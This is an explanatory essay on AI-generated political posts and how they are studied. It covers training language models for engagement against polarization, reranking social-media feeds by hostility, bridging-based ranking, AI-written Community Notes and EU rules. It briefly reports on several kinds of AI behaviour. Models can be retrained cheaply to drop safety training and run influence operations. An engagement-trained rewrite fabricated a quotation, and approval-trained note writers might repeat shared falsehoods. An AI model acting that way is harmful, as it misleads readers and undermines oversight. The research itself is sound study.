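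Fabricated images got more views than most of the other political categories, though not more than the harmless jokes and symbols, and some of them may have been hostile too. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 fact checks of content that AI had made or might have made. Politics came up in 71 of them, most often in fake videos of politicians or other public figures announcing policies that didn't exist. In the imaginary town, a fake video of Gold's mayor announcing the closure of the library would contain no insult, but it would probably make Blue readers angrier than a cartoon of the mayor as a rat. A system that gives each image one label would call the video fabricated and the cartoon defamatory. (The 112 cases can't show which kind spreads better, because fact-checkers chose them, partly for their potential to do harm.)

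Attacks can also look friendly. During Taiwan's Bluebird protests, supporters shared AI images of blue birds and other animals on Meta's Threads. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) reports that people used similar images to attack opponents, whom they called "Pro-Martial Law Toads". The paper's samples of popular AI images include toad goblins. A toxicity classifier that reads only text would miss these images, and one that analyses pictures might classify them as harmless cartoons.

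Another study suggests that AI content can spread without hostility. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, a system for adding corrections. The AI-made posts were more positive, more often entertaining and more likely to go viral than the others. This may differ from the Canadian result because users are more likely to write a note on a post that many people have seen. An AI image that nobody looked at would count in the Canadian data but would not appear in the Community Notes sample.

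*The Meme Is the Message* (2024) covers 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 American presidential election. Whether an image was a meme predicted its engagement better than whether AI had made it, though AI-made memes got some additional engagement. Users also tended to choose synthetic faces that looked happier than the faces in real photographs. Neither study separates hostile AI posts from friendly ones about the same subject, so a cheerful joke mocking Gold could count as positive, entertaining content.

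AI-written text is harder to study than AI-made images. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran detectors over posts about the 2024 American election and classed about 12 per cent of images but only 1.4 per cent of texts as AI-made. If a detector wrongly flagged one human tweet in a hundred, those errors would account for most of the 1.4 per cent, and a researcher comparing hostile and civil "AI" tweets would mostly be comparing tweets by people.

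As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the engagement of hostile and non-hostile AI-made political posts while holding the account and topic constant. Studies of human posts have come closer. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), for example, relates the content of politicians' own videos to the engagement they got. To study AI posts, researchers would need accounts known to use AI, so that they didn't have to rely on a detector, and human raters to label hostility, including hostility expressed without rude words. They would also need each post's view count, to tell whether readers liked a post more or the ranker had shown it to more people. Meta could do this with the pages and groups that ISD identified, because it has the view counts and can see the posts that failed as well as those that spread.

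## Can a model be trained to write engaging posts that are not divisive?

A publisher that trains a language model to attract readers can train it on other goals at the same time, such as avoiding divisive wording. How much engagement the publisher loses by doing this depends on how often the goals conflict. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan measured this loss for news articles in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, mostly using language models as the readers.

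### More engaging articles tend to be more divisive

The researchers started with 13,508 widely shared articles that the *New York Times* published between January 2019 and May 2021. GPT-4o mini scored each article from 1 to 10 for how engaging it was and, separately, how politically polarizing it was. Each extra point of engagement was associated with an average of 1.09 more points of polarization. The figure was still 1.07 after the researchers accounted for topic, so the link isn't just a result of politics being both interesting and divisive. But engagement explained only 14 per cent of the variation in polarization, so many articles must have scored high on one and not the other.

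They then asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite every article twice, once to be more engaging and once to be less so.

| Average score | Original | "More engaging" version | "Less engaging" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.68 | 8.99 | 3.10 |
| Polarization | 5.53 | 5.89 | 3.09 |

The rise in polarization is small, and the way GPT-4o mini scored the texts may have affected it. The model scored each original alone, but it scored the two rewrites side by side and had to explain which was more engaging or less polarizing. Comparing them directly could have led it to score them further apart.

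Cheng and colleagues also report that polarization rose most in the articles whose engagement rose most. But nearly every "more engaging" version scored 9 for engagement, so the articles that gained the most were those that started lowest. These tended to start with low polarization too, which left them more room to rise on both scales.

One original, headlined "'Covid-19 Parties' Probably Didn't Involve Intentional Spread", reported that health officials had withdrawn a claim that people were catching the virus on purpose. GPT-4o mini's more engaging version was headlined "The Shocking Rise of 'Covid-19 Parties': A Dangerous Gamble for Immunity?" It still mentioned the retraction, but only after calling the parties reckless. The researchers see this version as closer to the Democrats' case for strong public-health measures, although it mentions neither Democrats nor Republicans.

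### Training on pairs of texts

To control polarization directly, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They used Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward model.

The method turns around the earlier formula for the best policy $\pi$ under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

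$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

So a model's own probabilities imply the reward for which it would be the best policy. The next step assumes that the chance of a reader preferring text $y_w$ to text $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance. Because $Z$ is the same for both texts, it cancels out. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs in which readers preferred $y_w$:

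$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the winning text becomes more probable, compared with the starting model, and the losing text becomes less probable.

### Adding a second objective

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended this method to several objectives. The developer gives each objective a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the objectives are engagement ($E$) and low polarization ($P$), the total reward is $w_E r_E+w_P r_P$.

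The developer first trains a reward model for low polarization, $r_P$, on pairs that someone has ranked by how polarizing they are. The language model then trains on pairs ranked by engagement, with an adjusted loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_E}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}-w_P\big(r_P(y_w)-r_P(y_l)\big)\right]\right)$$

If the more engaging text, $y_w$, is also the more divisive one, its $r_P$ is lower than that of $y_l$, so the last term increases the total in the square brackets. The loss is then fairly low even before the model strongly favours $y_w$, so training pushes the model toward that text less. If the more engaging text is the less divisive one, the last term reduces the total and training pushes the model toward that text more.

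Zhou and colleagues prove that this gives the same best policy as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, and in their tests it needed about a third as much computation. They tried it on balancing helpfulness against harmlessness in a chatbot's answers, and on writing long answers that people prefer while keeping them relevant, accurate or complete. A developer can train several models with different weights, see how much worse they do on one goal as they improve on the other, and pick one.

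The earlier example shows the effect of the weights. In that example, 5 per cent of posts were hostile at the start, hostile posts got 1.67 times as many shares as others, and $\beta=0.1$. A hostile post's engagement reward was therefore 0.51 higher than a plain post's. Suppose the hostile post's low-polarization reward is 0.51 lower than the plain post's.

| Weight on low polarization | Hostile share after training |
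|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.7% |

Suppose another 5 per cent of the posts are funny and harmless, and people share them twice as much as plain posts. With equal weights, the output becomes 63 per cent funny and only 2 per cent hostile. A second objective can therefore leave a generator with plenty of ways to be engaging, provided it can find something else that people like.

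### What the second objective changed

Cheng and colleagues trained one version of Llama for engagement alone and another for engagement and low polarization, weighted equally. Both started from a version the researchers had fine-tuned on GPT-4o mini's more engaging rewrites. Each model then rewrote 983 articles held out of training. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the results first, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 students (who saw a sample of 70 articles) and one hired rater. The table shows average changes from the original articles, on scales from 1 to 10.

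| Rater | Engagement: engagement-only model | Engagement: two-objective model | Polarization: engagement-only model | Polarization: two-objective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +2.57 | +2.13 | +1.75 | +0.80 |
| Claude | +1.49 | +1.82 | +1.15 | +0.88 |
| Students | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| Hired rater | +1.39 | +1.31 | +1.89 | +1.42 |

Adding the second objective reduced polarization on all four sets of scores. By Gemini's scores, it removed more than half of the added polarization and about a sixth of the added engagement. By Claude's and the hired rater's scores, it removed only about a quarter of the added polarization but little or no engagement. On three of the four sets, the two-objective model's articles were still more polarizing than the originals. The researchers' claim that their model raises engagement without significantly increasing polarization is therefore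 too strong.

The students are the exception, but their scores are less certain than the paper suggests. The paper marks their average score of −0.20 as highly significant, even though with 180 students and a standard deviation of 2.73, it is only about one standard error from zero. The gap of 0.43 between the two models is about 2.2 standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

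To find out how the two-objective model achieved its results, the researchers had Gemini score the articles for twelve features of writing. Among the original articles, these features explained 61 per cent of the variation in polarization but only 16 per cent of the variation in engagement. Provocative language was associated with much higher polarization, balanced perspectives with lower polarization, and strong openings and storytelling with higher engagement. The two-objective model used less provocative language and more balanced perspectives than the engagement-only model. It also used strong openings and storytelling somewhat less.

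In one example, a story about coronavirus tests in Washington, both rewrites raised the engagement score from 6 to 8. The engagement-only version included the phrases "startling revelation" and "chilling message", and its polarization score rose from 6 to 7. The two-objective version included the phrase "stark divide", and its polarization score stayed at 6.

Neither objective covered accuracy. The researchers checked the 983 generated articles by hand and found factual problems in about 3 per cent. One article described a Supreme Court ruling in a case that the parties had settled before the court could hear it. The check may have missed subtler changes. In the story about coronavirus tests, the engagement-only version reworded the original's paraphrase of a historian's remark and put it in quotation marks.

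### A duller text or a less divisive one

The training pairs probably made the two goals seem to conflict more than they do. Each pair consisted of a "more engaging" and a "less engaging" version of an article, both written by GPT-4o mini, and the researchers used the same pairs for both objectives. The less polarizing text in a pair was therefore usually the duller one, so a reward model could learn to favour dull writing.

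The results fit this explanation. Raising the weight on low polarization from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarization by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1. Training a model only for low polarization lowered polarization by 3.3 points and engagement by 3.2. A model would learn the difference much better from pairs of equally engaging texts, one divisive and one not.

The trade-off improved when the researchers instead began by fine-tuning Llama on less polarizing rewrites and then added engagement as the second goal. The resulting articles were on average 0.78 points less polarizing than the originals, with no significant loss of engagement. The median article did better, losing 2 points of polarization and gaining 1 point of engagement, so a minority must have turned out much worse and worsened the averages.

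Putting both goals in a prompt gave the researchers less control. They asked ChatGPT for rewrites with 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the emphasis on engagement and the rest on reducing polarization, and the percentages made no significant difference. But percentages are an odd way to instruct a model, and a plain rule, such as not blaming the other party's voters, might work better, especially with current models, which are far more capable than those in this study.

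### Ratings are not clicks, and slant is not hostility

An article counted as engaging if a rater thought it would attract and hold attention. Nobody measured whether people clicked on these articles, shared them or read them to the end. A rating could easily miss other reasons people may have for sharing an article, such as to annoy an opponent.

GPT-4o mini wrote the rewrites and also scored them, and those scores determined which text was preferred in each training pair. Language models tend to favour their own writing, which is partly why the researchers used Gemini for the final comparison. That makes the test more independent but doesn't change the data the models learned from. On about 1,000 original articles, GPT-4o mini's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarization. These correlations are respectable, but they leave roughly half of the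 variation in the human scores unexplained.

The definition of polarization is a bigger problem for measuring out-group hostility. Human raters learned to call an article polarizing if it contained extreme views from Democrats or Republicans. The researchers note that for the *New York Times*, the score effectively measures how far left an article leans. An article could score high for proposing a very high wealth tax, even if it showed no contempt for anyone. The post "Your rent doubled. Thank a Gold voter." might not score high, because it blames a group but contains no extreme view about policy.

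A political campaign would probably have to give up more engagement than a newspaper to keep its generated posts civil. In the *Times* articles, provocative language correlated only weakly with engagement (0.24), so a model could drop much of it without losing much engagement. On partisan Facebook pages in early July 2024, Marks and colleagues found that hostile posts got over 40 per cent more engagement than others.

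### Filters and written principles

A developer can set how much weight a generator puts on being civil, run the same generator again with a different weight, and change what it learns from. Human authors also have goals besides engagement, but nobody can set or vary the weight that a politician puts on civility.

Suppose a campaign wants to fine-tune a model on its 1,000 most-liked posts, and half of them are hostile. It could first remove the hostile ones with a labeller like the one Gerard and colleagues used, which caught 93 per cent of posts with a given type of hostile framing. If it did equally well here, about 35 hostile posts would remain. It would also wrongly discard about 160 of the 500 civil ones, going by its false alarms in that test. The hostile share of the training data would fall from 50 to about 9 per cent. (The model would still know how to write hostile posts from its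 pretraining, but fine-tuning would no longer encourage them nearly as much.)

Developers can also train a model on written principles. Anthropic rewards its Claude models in training for answers that match a list of character traits. One trait in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is that Claude doesn't produce rhetoric that could "sow division" or serve as propaganda. An engagement reward that favoured hostile posts would work against this trait.

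In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer statement of principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that media optimised for engagement can fail people's long-term interests, and that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Anthropic uses the document to create training examples and to rank the model's answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Ranking produces pairs of better and worse answers, as when a reader chooses between two drafts, but the principles decide which answer is better.

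The published tests of Claude's political behaviour don't directly measure hostility. Anthropic gave several models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well. A model that wrote equally vicious attacks on either side on request could therefore score very well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 only 66 per cent.

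The wording of a principle may not determine what a model does. The trait about division also rules out rhetoric for political advertisements, but in the tests in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), creating campaign content is a legitimate request that Claude should carry out. A campaign could reasonably expect help with a post criticising Gold's budget, and the model has to judge where criticism becomes hostile framing.

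### Whoever trains or prompts the model last

A second objective lasts only as long as the people who control the model want it. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values instead of Anthropic's standards for even-handedness, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy. That policy forbids deceptive campaigns and fake content about politics, but an openly partisan attack on Gold may be neither deceptive nor fake. Askell and colleagues also say that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

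Safety training also doesn't remove the underlying ability. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a political influence operation by themselves. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training, but two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half without the safeguards.

The last developer to train an open model doesn't need anyone's permission. Cheng and colleagues made their engagement-only model by leaving out the polarization stage and putting all the weight on engagement. They also used the two-objective method to adjust political slant, with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage as the goals. Training only on the left-leaning goal moved the articles 1.29 points to the left of the centrist originals and raised their engagement scores by 1.50 points, although engagement was not a training goal. El and Zou's experiment, summed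 up in the title of *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, needed only an hour or two of training on one processor.

Earlier training against polarization can still limit how hostile a model becomes when a later developer retrains it for engagement. In the example above, a weight of 0.7 on low polarization reduced hostile posts to 0.7 per cent. If a campaign then trained that model on shares alone with $\beta=0.1$, about 53 per cent of its posts would be hostile, compared with 90 per cent if the campaign had started from the original model. The campaign could remove the remaining difference by training harder or for several rounds.

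Most people who post AI-written text never train a model, so the developer's choices matter more for them. The page owner in the previous section published 1,000 AI-made posts a month, including 50 hostile ones that might become hits. With the milder model, about seven would be hostile, unless the owner asked for more hostile posts.

Some publishers have a commercial reason to train a model to avoid divisiveness as well as to increase engagement. According to *The Polarization Trap*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, partisan content on news sites increased clicks or time on the site but made readers less willing to pay and more likely to cancel. A newspaper that relies on subscriptions could therefore lose money by training a model on clicks alone. This risk doesn't apply to a page that earns its money from views, and a political campaign may want its supporters to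 be angry.

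## Can feeds be ranked on something other than engagement, and at what cost?

A ranker, like a generator, can optimise for something besides engagement, such as low hostility. A language model can now judge how hostile a post is in seconds, and researchers have used such models to reorder people's feeds without the platforms' help. Changing which reactions the ranker rewards is a weaker remedy. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and reactions, saying it wanted to bring people closer together, but Rathje and colleagues point out that posts about the out-group were especially good at attracting both.

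### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and sent its posts to a language model. The model checked every political post for eight attitudes:

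- animosity toward the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other side's supporters
- biased judgement of politically contested facts

A post counted only if it expressed at least four of these, so a post like "Gold voters are gutless and none too bright" might well not have counted. Even so, about a tenth of the posts in participants' normal feeds met the threshold.

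After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added extra hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. The table compares each changed feed with unchanged ones, using figures from the study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). Feelings are measured on scales from 0 to 100.

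| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All the changes in feelings are statistically significant, and the researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans. They estimate that Americans' feelings toward the other party normally take about three years to change by two degrees. The effects on anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived.

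This is the best evidence that hostile posts in a feed affect how people feel about the other side. Gauthier and colleagues had found no such effect when they switched X's whole ranking on or off. The size of the effect is less certain, since the interval for the first figure after the experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. This may be because the added posts were nastier. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, they scored higher on the hostility scale.

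The two versions of the study report different effects on engagement. The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although the rate of likes fell from 4.96 to 4.15 per cent. In the published version, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes, and describes the drop as slight. The change in ranking probably did reduce time spent on X, but the reduction can't have been large.

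In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but among political posts, the hostile ones got no more than the moderate ones. A company might therefore lose less engagement by demoting only the most hostile political posts than by demoting all political posts.

### Five rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test, on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They gave 9,386 people either the platforms' normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

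- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same, and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- The third added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
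- The fifth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value.

Taken together, the five feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They reduced the full index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own. The estimates for all five feeds were in the same direction, but only those for the second and third were statistically significant individually.

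An effect this small would have been hard to detect in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict. The evidence for the effect is also not very strong. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten outcomes, the polarization result passed the usual threshold of 0.05, and they found no significant change in empathy or in support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, though, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a platform that made the change for everyone could get a larger effect.

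People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the platforms differed. The title is true of X but not of Facebook. The X result is enough to show that a platform's current ranking isn't always the best one, even for keeping people on the site.

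Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the feeds that added news or stereotype-defying posts. Both feeds included posts from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts users cared about. The second feed, which promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, looks like the best of the five because it reduced polarization with no significant loss of enjoyment.

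### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

In both of those experiments, researchers decided what a better feed was. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, left the choice to users. They used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues, such as caring, tradition and achievement. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gave each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A post's score is the sum of its ratings multiplied by the user's weights:

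$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_k$$

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, power to −1 and everything else to 0. A post thanking the fire brigade, rated 5 for caring, scores 5. A post demanding that Gold be driven out of the council, rated 4 for power and 1 for caring, scores −3.

The researchers tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by their values from X's own ranking. In the first study, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds made from their own "For You" posts, one of them ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified that feed 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This would fit with people recognising the feed in about half of the trials and guessing in the rest.

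In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who moved more than one. By the same calculation, people who moved more than one slider truly recognised the feed in only about a quarter of the trials. People seem to find it hard to see the effect of several values at once, which is a problem for a control meant to give them power over their feeds.

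When people built feeds with all 19 sliders, the order of posts was almost unrelated to X's order (rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that the current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want. But X had already selected all the posts for engagement, and any unrelated way of sorting them would give a correlation near zero.

None of this shows that such a feed would be less hostile, because hostility isn't one of the 19 values. A Blue supporter who gives "equality" more weight could get furious posts about Gold's treatment of the poor. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced hostility in the simulation by Milli and colleagues, but mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side.

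### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that people on different sides approve of, without asking anyone what counts as hostile. Researchers call this goal diverse approval. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) starts from the proportion of each group that agrees with a statement. A simple version of the rule then scores a post by its approval in the group that likes it least.

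Suppose the imaginary town has 1,000 Blue users and 1,000 Gold users, who all see three posts about the bridge.

| Post | Blue users who like it | Gold users who like it | Total likes | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gold would happily watch that bridge fall on you" | 40% | 2% | 420 | 2% |
| "Gold's budget leaves out the bridge repairs" | 25% | 8% | 330 | 8% |
| "The bridge closes on Monday; here is the detour" | 15% | 15% | 300 | 15% |

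Ranking by likes puts the insulting post first and the post about the detour last, and bridging reverses that order. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) uses a similar example, with the warning that the example simplifies both kinds of ranking.

The criticism of the budget also ranks below the post about the detour, even though it is civil and may be correct. Bridging scores posts on agreement, so it demotes fair criticism too, but less than it demotes abuse.

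Few platforms have used bridging to rank their feeds. Meta began using "diverse engagement" to rank comments in 2021, after internal experiments in which it led to less polarizing content and fewer views of bullying comments, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). The closest public test on posts is the fifth feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, although it used a language model to estimate whether both sides would approve of a post. On its own, this feed had no significant effect on polarization, and it was the only one of the five that seemed to reduce time spent on X. There is still little evidence for using bridging to rank a whole feed.

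### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest working example ranks corrections. Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who normally disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which predicts each rating from a few numbers:

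$$r_{un}\approx\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $r_{un}$ is the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The term $\mu$ is the average rating, and $i_u$ is how generous the user's ratings usually are. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint, and X uses it as the note's score.

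Suppose 900 Blue raters have a viewpoint of −1, 100 Gold raters have a viewpoint of 1, all are equally generous and the average rating is 0.5. Every Blue rater and no Gold rater finds note A helpful. The formula fits these ratings perfectly when note A has a viewpoint of −0.5 and a score of 0, because the raters' politics explains all the differences between their ratings. Eighty per cent of each side finds note B helpful, which gives it a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.3. Note B scores higher, although 90 per cent of all raters find note A helpful and only 80 per cent find note B helpful.

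The software works out viewpoints from past ratings, without being told who is Blue or Gold, and in practice they closely match left and right. The real calculation also pulls every score toward zero, which puts notes with few ratings at the greatest disadvantage.

The standard is strict. X shows about one in ten notes written by humans, according to its team's figures, which exclude notes with too few ratings to judge.

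### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI systems that propose Community Notes, but only humans rate the notes, as set out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). AI systems now do most of the writing. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones in June 2026. By September, AI writers had helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86 per cent.

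One of the models behind that writer is a version of Grok trained on what raters had previously found helpful. Like the generators in the experiments with simulated readers and Reddit votes, it is trained on audience approval, but the system around it is designed to win approval from both sides. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to be shown, and the software deletes notes that get poor early ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another version X has tried, in which an AI revises its draft in response to people's ratings and suggestions.

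An independent test suggests that AI notes suit this kind of audience fairly well. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Left-leaning raters favoured them by nearly the same margin, and right-leaning raters by only about 1 point. Raters' comments suggested that the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources.

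X still displayed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, against 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes had usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

This is encouraging, because rewarding a generator for approval from both sides seems to favour neutral wording. But the AI writers were also instructed to be neutral and to cite sources, and no published comparison separates the effect of those instructions from the effect of the reward.

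Critics worry that too few contributors write X's Community Notes. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and their owners' settings shaped which topics and languages they covered. The human programme was already concentrated, since the top 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024, as Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports. Eight operators who can each change a prompt are still a bigger risk than a few hundred very active volunteers. Human raters limit that risk by rejecting bad notes, but they can only choose among the notes that are proposed.

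People can also approve of a note that is inaccurate. Miller and colleagues judge their writer by how many of its notes get shown, which is roughly what they trained it to achieve. If both sides believe the same false claim, a note that repeats it could do well.

Notes are a poor remedy for hostility. A note can correct the claim that Gold stole the bridge money, but "Gold voters are gutless" makes no factual claim to correct. The think tank R Street studied seven months of data for *AI Writers on Community Notes* and found that the most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. R Street attributes this partly to AI writers picking posts that make no factual claim.

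### Why engagement may win anyway

Facebook has tried demoting posts that its users would consider bad for the world, the New York Times reported in November 2020. The company asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict those answers and demoted posts that were predicted to be rated bad. The change reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The engineers then tried a weaker demotion, which Facebook approved. It left more of the bad posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits.

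The company kept the second objective but reduced its weight until it no longer lowered engagement, and accepted whatever improvement was left. A newspaper's account of internal documents can't show how large that improvement was, but the episode is a good guide to how a company might treat any of the methods above.

A field experiment points to the same cost. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements.

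Small drops in viewing time add up for a company that sells attention. If 100 million people each spent 22 seconds less a day on a site, as participants did on Facebook in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the site would lose over 600,000 hours of viewing every day. Some of that time would probably go to competitors. If only one company demotes hostile posts, it therefore takes the whole loss, while any benefit to public life is shared. It would lose less if all its competitors demoted them too.

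Ranking feeds on something other than engagement may not always reduce engagement. Time on X went up in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and in the Bluesky experiment, people with the "diversified extremity" feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed. A feed that people like better might keep them on a platform for years, which a six-week or six-month test can't measure. But companies can see a drop in time spent within days, while better moods and loyalty take much longer to show. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often decide which changes to launch based on engagement.

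People outside the social media companies may supply such feeds instead. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open software that would let Bluesky users choose or design their own feeds. This approach doesn't need a company's consent, but only people who look for a calmer feed will get one.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts some pressure on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks from their ranking systems. These risks include harm to civic debate, elections and public security. Platforms must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them, and the law lists changing the ranking as one such step. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per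 cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The law doesn't ban engagement-based ranking or set a limit on hostility. A company could argue that its feed does little harm to civic debate, citing the experiments that found no effect on affective polarization. Regulators could respond with Piccardi and colleagues' result. Both would have a case, because the effects are around two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

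A separate rule requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). Platforms usually comply by offering a chronological feed. But a feed without profiling can still rank posts by engagement. For example, a list of the most-liked posts in the country uses nobody's profile and could be full of attacks. On Bluesky, posts that were popular across the platform were more toxic than posts from accounts that users followed.

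The option may also change little for people who take it, because they keep the accounts that the ranked feed led them to follow.

### Who decides which posts are hostile

Any feed that demotes hostility needs a definition of it, and some definitions are political. One of Piccardi and colleagues' eight categories is support for undemocratic candidates. A Blue supporter and a Gold supporter may agree that such candidates are dangerous but disagree about which candidates are undemocratic. The language model's labels matched human judgement about as well as trained annotators matched one another, but annotators can share a bias. Demoting a post only if it fits four categories reduces the problem, because one disputed label isn't enough by itself.

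With bridging, no single judge makes the decision. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging is neutral between viewpoints and doesn't require a platform or government to rule overtly on what people may say. That is largely right about individual posts, but someone still has to choose whose approval counts, and a small group outside both main sides may have no influence on the result.

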